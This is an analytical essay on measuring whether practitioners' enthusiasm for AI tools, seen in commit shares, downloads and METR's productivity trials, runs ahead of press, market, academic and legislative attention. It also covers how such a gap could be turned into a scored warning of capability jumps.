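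Download counts also include automated downloads, which don't reflect enthusiasm. For example, a company's test system may download the same package every time an engineer changes a line of code. Counts can miss real users too. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) records 24.8 million weekly downloads of coding agents from npm, a public library of software packages, but treats this as a minimum because the leading agents have moved to their own installers. A tool can therefore gain users while its npm count falls.

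AI companies charge many customers by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Tokens bought measure how much people use a model after they have tried it, but the count can rise for reasons other than enthusiasm, such as a price cut or a new agent that rereads its files before every step. Flat monthly subscriptions also weaken the link between use and payment. O'Laughlin and colleagues put a top subscription at $200 a month, or about $6 to $7 a day, compared with $350 to $500 a day for a typical American knowledge worker. At those prices, an employer can reasonably buy subscriptions for a whole team with only a modest hope that they will help, so the purchase is weak evidence of what the team thinks.

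### Share of code commits

Some coding agents label the commits (saved changes to a project's code) that they help write, so outsiders can count them. O'Laughlin and colleagues reported on 5 February 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was writing 4% of all public commits on GitHub. Their article appeared the same week that investors sold software shares heavily, so it gave no advance notice of the sell-off, although anyone could have counted the labels earlier.

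AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) covers a longer period. In the week of 29 September 2025, Claude Code made 180,000 of 27.7 million public commits, or about 0.7%. In the week of 16 March 2026, it made 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5%. Its commits had grown about fourteenfold but its share only about sevenfold, because total commits had doubled. AI tools probably caused part of that doubling, so the growth in share understates how much Claude Code use grew.

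O'Laughlin and colleagues forecast that the share would exceed 20% by the end of 2026. In late November, Amplifying counted 3.8 million labelled commits a week. Even if total commits had not grown since March, that would be under 7%. Pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into a project, give a much higher figure: on one day at the end of November, 17.5% of new public pull requests carried Claude Code's label. The choice of unit makes a large difference, and so does the choice of projects:

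- *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages. Commits that declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% of the total in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.
- The same article describes a count by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk, which covered 15 large projects in the first half of 2026 and found less than 1%. The wider count found 4.13% for the same six months, but it also looked for four kinds of label where O'Grady had looked for two.
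- *Agentic Much?* (2026) counted projects instead of commits and estimated that 15.85% to 22.60% of 129,134 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents.

An observer can still compare any one of these series with its own past, but only while the labelling stays the same, and it often changes. According to Amplifying, the code editor Cursor labelled almost nothing before February 2026, then began labelling roughly a million commits a month. The company had only changed how it labelled work, but on a chart this would look like a burst of enthusiasm. OpenAI's agent Codex briefly seemed to vanish in November 2025 when one of the signals used to count it disappeared. Labels can also get lost when programmers combine several commits into one. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, some of its larger estimates can swing by 30 to 40% between runs, so a rise of that size in one week may be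 noise.

More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes an analysis of 28 million test runs by CircleCI, whose software tests code automatically. Overall activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main branch, which holds the official version of a project, fell by 7%.

### METR's 2025 trial

None of these counts measures whether practitioners are right about the tools they use. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a randomised trial for METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real tasks from their work, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without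 AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task.

The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The average task took two hours. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, although they were free to use any tool or none. The researchers measured the effect as:

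S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A positive S means that AI slowed the developers down. They had forecast an S of −24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. Outside experts had also predicted a speedup, with economists forecasting an S of −39% and machine-learning researchers −38%.

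The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how much AI helped. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they couldn't.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for the AI to contribute, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues therefore caution that AI might still speed up work on small or unfamiliar projects. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown could have been very small. The difference between belief and measurement is more certain, since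 even the bottom of the interval is 22 percentage points above what the developers believed.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. It covered 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reported in February that AI changed task times by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include a possible slowdown.

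METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

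A trial can understate AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 15, a 25% reduction. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI helps with, the trial covers only six tasks, and AI cuts their total from 12 hours to 11, a reduction of about 8%. Randomisation can't correct this, because the developer removes the tasks before they are randomised.

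METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the speedup. But it doesn't know how long the missing tasks would have taken, so it can't calculate the true figure. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long any one task had taken.

The refusals showed a change in behaviour that a survey of opinions might have missed, since developers had been enthusiastic all along. In the first trial, they thought AI saved them 20% of their time, yet they still agreed to do about half their tasks without it. In the second, a growing share refused to do so. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but the lower pay probably contributed.

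Asking people what they would give up is a weaker substitute. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI for that month. Nobody had to pay, and METR used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the salaries. Some answers exceeded the respondent's estimated pay. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents will lose access for a month, which would measure reliance much better.

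### Does enthusiasm follow ability?

In the 2025 trial, developers were wrong about whether AI was helping them, which shows that practitioners' level of enthusiasm is a poor guide to AI's ability.

The gap signal depends on changes, though. If practitioners always overestimated the time AI saves by about 40 percentage points, their estimates would still rise by the right amount when the tools improved. Nobody has shown that the error is that steady. The first trial measured it once, and the selection problem in the second trial prevents a reliable comparison.

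In METR's survey, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. The rise is in the expected direction, but respondents gave both figures in 2026, and their current enthusiasm may have affected their memory of the year before. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. If knowing about a study can change people's estimates, the size of the error probably varies.

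Speed is also an indirect measure of ability. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of the same projects, though they usually left out documentation or important tests. A developer could be right that the model had done something impressive and still lose time finishing the job. The trial is stronger evidence against using enthusiasm to judge productivity than against using it to judge what models can do.

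Refusal to work without a tool is also an imperfect measure, even though it requires a sacrifice, because people can rely on a tool out of habit. Becker and colleagues found that many developers kept using Cursor despite the slowdown, and some said that working with AI took less effort. Those developers may have been trading speed for ease, which would make their continued use reasonable but weak evidence of any gain in ability.

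Reliance can also grow because people lose skills. O'Laughlin and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had noticed that his ability to write code by hand was slowly declining. If developers get worse at working without a tool, it becomes harder to give up even when the model hasn't improved. This kind of reliance might also persist after a better alternative appeared, so it would be a slow indicator of the next jump.

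The timing of refusals to work without AI could help show whether they come from habit and loss of skill or from a jump in the tool's ability. Habit and loss of skill should build up gradually and be strongest among long-term users. A jump in ability should produce a sudden rise in refusals soon after a release, including among people who have only just started using the tool. METR's second trial can't separate these explanations because it lasted for months while the tools, the developers' experience and their expectations all changed together. In a better test, researchers would offer some developers work without AI just before a major release and others the same work at the same pay just after it, then record how many in each group refused.

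## Measuring press, market, academic and policy attention

A gap signal also requires that institutions have not yet noticed what practitioners are excited about. Newspapers, investors, academics, legislatures and government agencies each need a separate measure. A good count would have dates precise enough to compare with a model release and would rise only when people in the institution noticed a new ability. No available count fully meets both conditions.

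### News coverage

The simplest measure of press attention is the share of a newspaper's articles that mention AI, which adjusts for changes in how much the paper publishes. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tracks the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk, which stayed low until 2016. Yearly shares are too coarse to compare with the date of a model release, but every article is dated, so an observer could calculate weekly shares.

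The results depend heavily on the search terms. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-analysis firm Carma, covers 12,000 articles that 500 leading outlets published in 2025. ChatGPT featured in 36% of the coverage, DeepSeek in 19%, Google's Gemini in 11% and Claude in 4%. Yet by that September, developers were publishing a lot of code written with Claude Code. Reporters may have been slow to notice this, or they may have sensibly written about the product that most of their readers used. Either way, the number of articles about a model is a poor guide to its ability. Tracking how coverage of Claude changes over time avoids part of this problem.

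### Share prices

Economists measure the market's response to an event with abnormal returns:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share would normally have risen 0.2% on a given day but fell 3%, its abnormal return was −3.2%. The total response over several days is the sum of the daily abnormal returns. For measuring attention, the size of the response matters more than its direction, since good news for one company may be bad news for its rivals. A small response doesn't prove that investors were inattentive, because they may have expected the news and already priced it in.

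Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied 65 model releases. They measured how closely each company's share price moved with growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models. They then compared the fifth of companies with the most positive exposure to the fifth with the least positive. After 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the first group outperformed the second by 1.7% over five trading days. Adjusting for standard influences such as company size and recent price trends cut this to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level.

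The difference levelled off about five days after a release, which suggests that markets respond within days rather than months. It had started to widen before the release. Investors may have heard leaks or guessed that a new model was coming, or companies may tend to release models when AI shares are already rising. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) measures returns from 15 days before each release, which would capture such early movements. The method used by Borri and colleagues has a drawback for the gap signal because their choice of shares depends on practitioners' use of AI, so practitioner enthusiasm would affect both sides of the comparison.

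The delay between a model's release and the market reaction has varied considerably. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the reactions to two Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage data and outside analyses had circulated. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the reaction was almost immediate. Between the close on 15 July and the close on 17 July, the Nasdaq 100 index fell 3.1%, while shares in the rival Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%.

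Taboga warns against treating these falls as effects of the releases. Both came during earnings seasons, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed escalation of the US-Iran war. The war is a less convincing explanation for the much larger falls at Moonshot's direct rivals. Investors may have started watching Chinese releases more closely after R1, but two cases aren't enough to show that markets in general now react faster.

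### Academic papers

The age of the models that researchers test shows how current academic attention is. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compared language models. At publication, the median model had been available for 474 days, or nearly 16 months. The median was 246 days in 2023, 482 in 2024, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. Some of the early rise was unavoidable, because few widely used models were more than a year old in 2023. By 2026, 69% of the publications tested models at least a year old.

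Age is an imperfect measure of how far a model is behind, since an old flagship model can be more capable than a new budget one. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured the difference in capability instead. They searched OpenAlex, an index of academic work, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and 1 April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. For each paper with enough information, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index to calculate:

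gap = ECI of the best public model at the time of testing − ECI of the best model tested

Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the models tested and the best available models was 10.45 points. About 17% of papers tested the best model available. The best models were improving by about 12.5 points a year, so the gap equals about ten months of progress. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year, which implies that the models in papers were improving about two-thirds as fast as the best ones.

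The size of the gap depends on when researchers ran their tests, and only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other assumptions:

| Assumed date of testing, where the paper gives none | Median gap in ECI points | Approximate months of progress |
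|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 | 14 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 10 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 | 4 |
| No assumption: only papers that state a date | 3.52 | 3 |

The 746 papers in the last row may not be typical. For example, 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of coding papers. But the median for the 746 papers is close to the one for a 365-day delay, so researchers may be choosing fairly current models and then taking about a year to publish. The results would still be about 14 months behind on the day they were published. For measuring institutional attention, that delay matters more than how current the models were when researchers tested them.

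Vague model names also add uncertainty. Many papers give the model's name only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. When they instead guessed the version from the paper's date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

### Legislatures and government agencies

One measure of legislative attention is the number of times AI is mentioned in official proceedings. *Policy and Governance*, a chapter in Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, counted 1,889 mentions across 75 countries in 2024, up 21.3% from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the 2016 total.

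Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) measures attention in the US Congress by the number of witnesses at its hearings on AI. There were 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the surge came within about a year of the release, but annual totals can't date it more precisely. Hearings and speeches have exact dates, so they could be counted weekly, but those counts would also reflect the legislature's calendar. They would fall to zero during a recess even if a much more capable model had just come out.

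Laws take longer to pass and have several dates. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2024, but the state later moved key compliance deadlines to mid-2026. The first hearing or speech about a new ability is therefore a better sign of attention than the date a law takes effect. The number of laws is also a poor measure of their importance. Stanford HAI counts a large bill with several AI provisions as one law when it compares G20 countries. Its tally of US state laws, which reached 150 in 2025, includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

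Executive bodies can act without waiting for a legislature. Stanford HAI recorded 58 AI-related federal regulations in the US in 2025, compared with one in 2016. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 2025 regulations. But official actions often have causes unrelated to AI's abilities. On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, which replaced his predecessor's AI policy. DeepSeek had released R1 on the day he took office, so someone simply counting official actions might mistake the order for a fast response to the model.

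### Attention without understanding

People can pay close attention to AI and still be wrong about what it can do. METR's chart of time horizons is an example. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 *New York Times* article in The Star, describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and notes that *MIT Technology Review* called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Some people treated it as evidence that AI would soon be able to do most skilled work, although it doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace.

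Academic abstracts can also mislead readers. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts present their conclusions as about "AI" or language models in general rather than the particular models tested. An AI model classified about 42% of the abstracts this way, but comparison with two human coders' labels showed that it missed about a quarter of the real cases and wrongly included about one in twenty of the others. The 52.5% estimate corrects for both errors. The odds that an abstract would generalise in this way rose by 23% with each year of publication.

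Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example in which a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads the headline may become less informed about current systems, even though the article increases measured press attention.

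However, as Gringras and Salahshoor note, a study that tests outdated models can still reach a correct conclusion. They found no clear link between a larger gap from the frontier and more negative results, and they did not repeat any of the studies with better models.

News coverage can be accurate and still miss a jump in AI capability. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three prominent US daily newspapers, found that their AI coverage was mostly cautious and emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future. That is a reasonable way to inform readers about products they already use, but a count of AI articles gives one about last year's chatbot the same weight as one about an ability that developers discovered last week.

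Legislators' understanding depends partly on who advises them. According to Stanford HAI, the share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings who came from industry rose from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in the one that began in 2025. Over the same period, academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. Company witnesses probably know more about the latest models, but they want to sell products and influence regulation.

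A count of parliamentary mentions can also understate what a government knows about AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models itself. Gringras and Salahshoor describe its work as tracking progress across models and elicitation methods, and treating any single benchmark result as a snapshot. Its staff could recognise a jump in capabilities while members of parliament were still debating older systems.

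An observer could measure understanding more directly by recording the newest model named in each article, speech or hearing. If mentions of AI doubled but most speakers still described a model from two years earlier, attention would have risen without understanding improving much. This method would still miss confidential briefings, and it would overstate the understanding of people who name a new model without knowing what it can do.

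### Rumours and constant coverage

The third premise of the argument for the gap signal is that institutions react later than practitioners. This premise was easier to defend when a new model was news mainly to the people who used it. In August 2026, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* described online excitement about unreleased models. A typical rumour starts with an X account called "leo", which has more than 34,000 followers. Another, "Chubby", passes it on to more than 130,000, and then writers, investors and executives add theories. That week, people were speculating that Anthropic was already testing Claude Fable 5.1 on some accounts.

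News reports about rumours like these produce a reverse gap, leaving practitioners little chance to alert the press that a model is coming. Practitioners may still be first to find out what it can do, because a rumour about a release date contains little information about the model's abilities. Axios cautions that the rumours are "noisy and sometimes wrong".

The third premise therefore no longer holds reliably for the press or for investors, who responded almost immediately to Kimi K3. It still holds for most academic papers and probably for most legislation. But a signal that comes a year before the academic literature gives little warning if newspapers have already covered the model.

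Constant coverage also makes gaps between practitioner enthusiasm and press attention hard to interpret. Suppose a newspaper published five articles a day about AI for four years and has published 50 a day for the past year. If the baseline is the full five years, its attention now always counts as high, so a gap can't open however excited practitioners become. A gap can open if the baseline is the past three months, when 50 a day was normal, but it shows only that already heavy coverage has not increased further. The newspaper can also publish only so many more articles, so the count might barely move even if its reporters recognised a major jump at once, and an observer would wrongly conclude that they had missed it.

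Counting mentions of a particular model, rather than AI in general, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts about five families of models on the social network Bluesky from January 2025 to August 2026. The users studied came from academic and AI-related communities, so the results illustrate how attention can behave but don't measure press coverage. Posts about DeepSeek peaked when it released R1 and then fell to a low, steady level, which would make another burst easy to see. Posts about Claude rose in early 2026 and stayed high, with further spikes when Anthropic released Fable 5 and during a backlash over military use of the model.

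The military controversy drew attention to Claude for reasons that had little to do with a new ability. If a newspaper count included such stories, a scandal in the same week that developers discovered a jump could close the measured gap between developer and press attention, even if no reporter had noticed the jump.

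## Turning the gap into a warning and scoring it

To use a gap between practitioner enthusiasm and institutional attention as a warning, an observer has to decide in advance how large the gap must be and how soon a capability jump must follow.

### Building the indicator

The first step is to put the counts on a common scale. For a weekly count x, such as posts about AI models, enthusiasm is:

E = (x − m) / s

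Here m is the average count over a recent period, perhaps the past 26 weeks, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count usually varies. The current week stays out of the average, because otherwise a burst would partly hide itself. An E of 2 means that the count is two standard deviations above normal. The same calculation for newspaper articles gives attention, A, and the gap is:

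G = E − A

G can also rise when practitioners are no more excited than usual. Newspapers publish less in a holiday week, so A might fall to −2 while E stays at 0, which would raise G to 2. A sensible alarm rule therefore requires both E and G to be high.

The table below uses invented numbers. Posts normally average 200 a week with a standard deviation of 40, and articles average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A real indicator would update these figures every week. An alarm starts when E and G both reach 2 and ends when either falls below 2. An alarm is a hit if a model that represents a capability jump comes out in the alarm's first week or the next three weeks. Otherwise it is a false alarm. A jump that no alarm covers is a miss.

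| Week | Posts | Articles | E | A | G | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| 2 | 320 | 55 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Model X, a jump, comes out; alarm starts |
| 3 | 360 | 60 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Alarm continues |
| 4 | 320 | 75 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Newspapers take notice |
| 5 | 240 | 65 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | An independent test confirms the jump |
| 6 | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
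| 7 | 300 | 50 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | A company cuts its prices; alarm starts |
| 8 | 240 | 55 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| 9 | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 10 | 200 | 60 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Rumours about Model Y |
| 11 | 280 | 80 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | Model Y, a jump, comes out |

The first alarm was a hit with zero lead time before the jump, but it came two weeks before newspapers took notice and three weeks before the test result. The price cut set off a false alarm. Model Y was a miss because the rumours had brought heavy coverage before practitioners could use it.

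If the window were one week longer, the price-cut alarm would count as a hit with a four-week lead time, and the indicator would have caught both jumps instead of one. Anyone choosing the window afterwards would be tempted to choose the longer one.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose an indicator raises an alarm in 80% of the months that contain a jump and in 20% of the months that don't. The chance that an alarm is right also depends on the base rate, which is how often jumps happen. Over 120 months, the expected results would be:

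| | Jumps in a quarter of months | Jumps in one month in twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Months with a jump | 30 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 24 | 8 |
| Months without a jump | 90 | 110 |
| False alarms | 18 | 22 |
| Chance that an alarm means a jump | 24/42 = 57% | 8/30 = 27% |
| Chance of a jump in a month with no alarm | 6/78 = 8% | 2/90 = 2% |

The indicator is equally good in both columns. When jumps are rare, there are simply more months in which it can go wrong.

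Recent history looks more like the second column. One rule suggested earlier defines a jump as a single step worth at least six months of progress at the earlier pace. In Epoch AI's list of record ECI scores, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, against 130.0 for the previous best model. Models without reasoning were improving by about 6 points a year, so the step was worth about 13 months of progress. That December, o1 added 6 points, which was a year's progress at the old pace but only about five months' at the new pace of 14 points a year. From January 2025 to July 2026, no new record added more than 3.2 points. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's 166, a gap that would be large enough to count as a jump.

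That makes two or three jumps in 27 months, or one every nine to fourteen months. A 27% chance of a jump could still justify cheap preparations, since it is about three times the 8% chance in an average month. But two or three jumps are far too few to measure an indicator's detection rate. Even an indicator that caught eight of ten jumps could plausibly have a true detection rate from 44% to 97%.

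### Famous cases and fair samples

People remember programmers' excitement only when a breakthrough followed. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, gives a medical example of the same problem. His software, which looks for rising topics in research papers, dates the rise of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir to July 2011, when only eight papers mentioned it. American regulators approved the drug 29 months later. But Gracia chose the case because it was famous, and he says it demonstrates nothing. The lead time also ranges from seven to 29 months depending on how he calculates the starting date.

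He then tested whether the strength of the early signal could separate successful molecules from failures. Across 109 molecules that survived and 16 that didn't, it did no better than chance. If enthusiasm for AI behaves the same way, a larger burst would not be a more reliable signal.

A fair study of the gap signal needs two samples. The first takes every jump that meets a fixed rule and checks whether an alarm came before it, which gives the detection rate. It can't show how many alarms were false, because it includes only periods that ended in a jump. The second takes every burst of enthusiasm, including the forgotten ones, and follows each for a fixed period. This gives the share of alarms that were right, but it leaves out jumps that nobody was excited about.

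Gracia also recommends comparing the results with random choices from the same candidates. When he picked 120 medical topics at random from all those he tracked, about two later grew enormously. Random picks from his software's shortlist produced about 27. Similarly, an AI observer who considers only weeks with a major release will score more hits by luck than one who considers every week.

### Looking back from April 2024

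The acceleration in AI progress that researchers date to April 2024 seems a natural case for the first kind of sample. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the best-fitting break in the ECI trend on 8 April 2024. Practitioners had plenty to be excited about that month, because Mistral AI released its open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B on 17 April and Meta released Llama 3 the next day.

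However, neither model set a new record for capability. In Epoch AI's list, Mixtral 8x22B scored 121.2 and the larger Llama 3 model scored 122.6, while a version of GPT-4 Turbo released on 9 April scored 127.6. That version beat the previous record by only 1.1 points. Any burst of enthusiasm for the open models would have been about what people could download and run, and its timing would not make it a warning of faster progress.

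The date of the break is also too uncertain to test a lead time of weeks. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so almost any burst in those 17 months could be counted as a warning. GitHub star counts from 2024 are a poor source of warnings because fake-star campaigns surged that year.

There may have been no event in April. The method fits two straight lines that have to meet, so a sudden step in September could pull the meeting point back several months. A line drawn backwards from o1-mini's score at 14 points a year reaches GPT-4 Turbo's level in January 2024, although GPT-4 Turbo did not reach that score until April. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* also raises the possibility that the acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizons comes from a shared flaw in measurement, since the choice of benchmarks depends partly on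 the models available.

So April 2024 counts as neither a hit nor a miss. The release of the first reasoning models that September would be a better starting point.

### Weak-signal methods in other fields

Researchers have tested similar methods on news and scientific papers. *Tracking the Evolution of Foresight Signals in News Data* (Navasartian, 2026), an Association for Computational Linguistics workshop paper, analysed 56,994 European articles about electric vehicles. It grouped the articles into topics each month, linked similar topics over time, and identified bursts from how unevenly a topic's appearances were spaced. Of the 124 topics that appeared at least three times, 53 had a burst.

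Navasartian examined three of them closely. Fears that Chinese cars could spy on British drivers first appeared in July 2023 and burst in March 2024, about a year before a proposed ban. Concern about lithium supplies appeared in 2019 but burst only at the end of 2021, when companies were already responding. Concern about job losses from the end of petrol and diesel cars burst as the European Union was settling its ban on new ones. Navasartian concludes that bursts usually come when an issue is consolidating, not when it is first emerging.

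The study had no independent list of outcomes, so it can't provide a hit rate. News articles are also closer to institutional attention than to practitioner enthusiasm, and programmers' posts might burst earlier. The result is still a reason to check whether enthusiasm rises before an AI development or only after it is well established.

Gracia did score a burst-detection method, on medical research. He let it choose 20 topics a year for six years, then checked each topic three years later:

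| Method | Picks that at least tripled and reached 100 papers a year | Picks that shrank by at least 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Burst detection was about 25 times as good as chance at finding topics that would grow, but no better than chance at avoiding those that would shrink. Gracia's own software did much better, with 85 successes and three failures. However, he developed it on the same years, already knowing the outcomes, and his company keeps the method secret. A stronger test will come in 2029 and 2030, when he is due to score six sets of predictions whose outcomes nobody yet knows.

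Canadian government researchers Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2022) propose combining machine learning with weak-signal analysis to identify emerging technologies early, in *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning*. Navasartian argues that a later method by the same researchers probably overlooks many weak signals, because it pools data from the whole period and some signals disappear for long stretches before returning. The National Research Council's overview, *Early detection of emerging technologies* (Government of Canada), suggests that adding social media data to patent analysis can improve detection. That is encouraging for the gap signal, but the overview gives no hit rates.

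The most ambitious attempt was FUSE, a programme run from 2011 to 2017 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It aimed to give analysts two to five years' notice of emerging technologies. According to Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, its main difficulty was finding a defensible way to define and measure success. One of the three was the programme's founding manager. After trying several measures, FUSE borrowed one from weather forecasting:

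critical success index = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

The best three-day forecasts of major storms are right about one time in three and miss about half of the storms. For every hit, there are about two false alarms and one miss, so hits make up about 25% of the total, and this score became the standard. If jumps occurred in one month in twelve, the imaginary indicator from the base-rate table would just meet that standard, with 8 hits, 22 false alarms and 2 misses.

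Klavans and colleagues applied this standard to about 100,000 groups of related papers, trying to predict which would grow exceptionally over three years. Their predictions met it in six of nine fields. In computing, 43% of their 2014 predictions were right, although only about 5% of the groups grew that fast. But they met the standard only after excluding groups with fewer than 20 papers, which would be the most useful to catch early. They also set the number of predictions at 1.5 times the number of groups that actually grew exceptionally, which a real forecaster could not have known.

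They consider such methods unsuitable for forecasts less than two years ahead, because papers take so long to appear. Posts and downloads don't have that delay, but the results from research papers show only that activity data can predict growth, not that it can predict an AI jump weeks ahead.

### Competing with trend lines and forecasters

A gap signal is useful only if it improves on warnings people already have. The simplest alternative is to extend the benchmark trend. A straight line through the ECI scores of o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025 predicts a record of 162.4 by 9 June 2026. Epoch AI lists Claude Fable 5, released that day, at 162.5. A line starting from o1 instead would have predicted 159.6, so the match is partly luck, but even that error is only about two and a half months of progress.

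Forecasters provide another comparison. In a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
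| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named computers or technological advances as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so forecasters who answered later had already seen much of the year's gain.

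They did worse on the last two questions, which are close to the two halves of the gap signal. They underestimated revenue, which partly reflects how much people use AI, by almost half. They also expected about three times too much public concern, which is a form of attention. The gap between use and attention therefore grew much wider than they expected. Practitioner data might have improved their revenue forecast, but that would be a warning about adoption, not about a jump in capability.

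Earlier forecasters were much too cautious about AI capability. In a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, subject experts gave the scores that AI later reached on three benchmarks a 21% to 44% chance, while superforecasters gave them 7% to 20%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar exercise from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. An analyst who relied on superforecasters in those years would have had more to gain from listening to practitioners.

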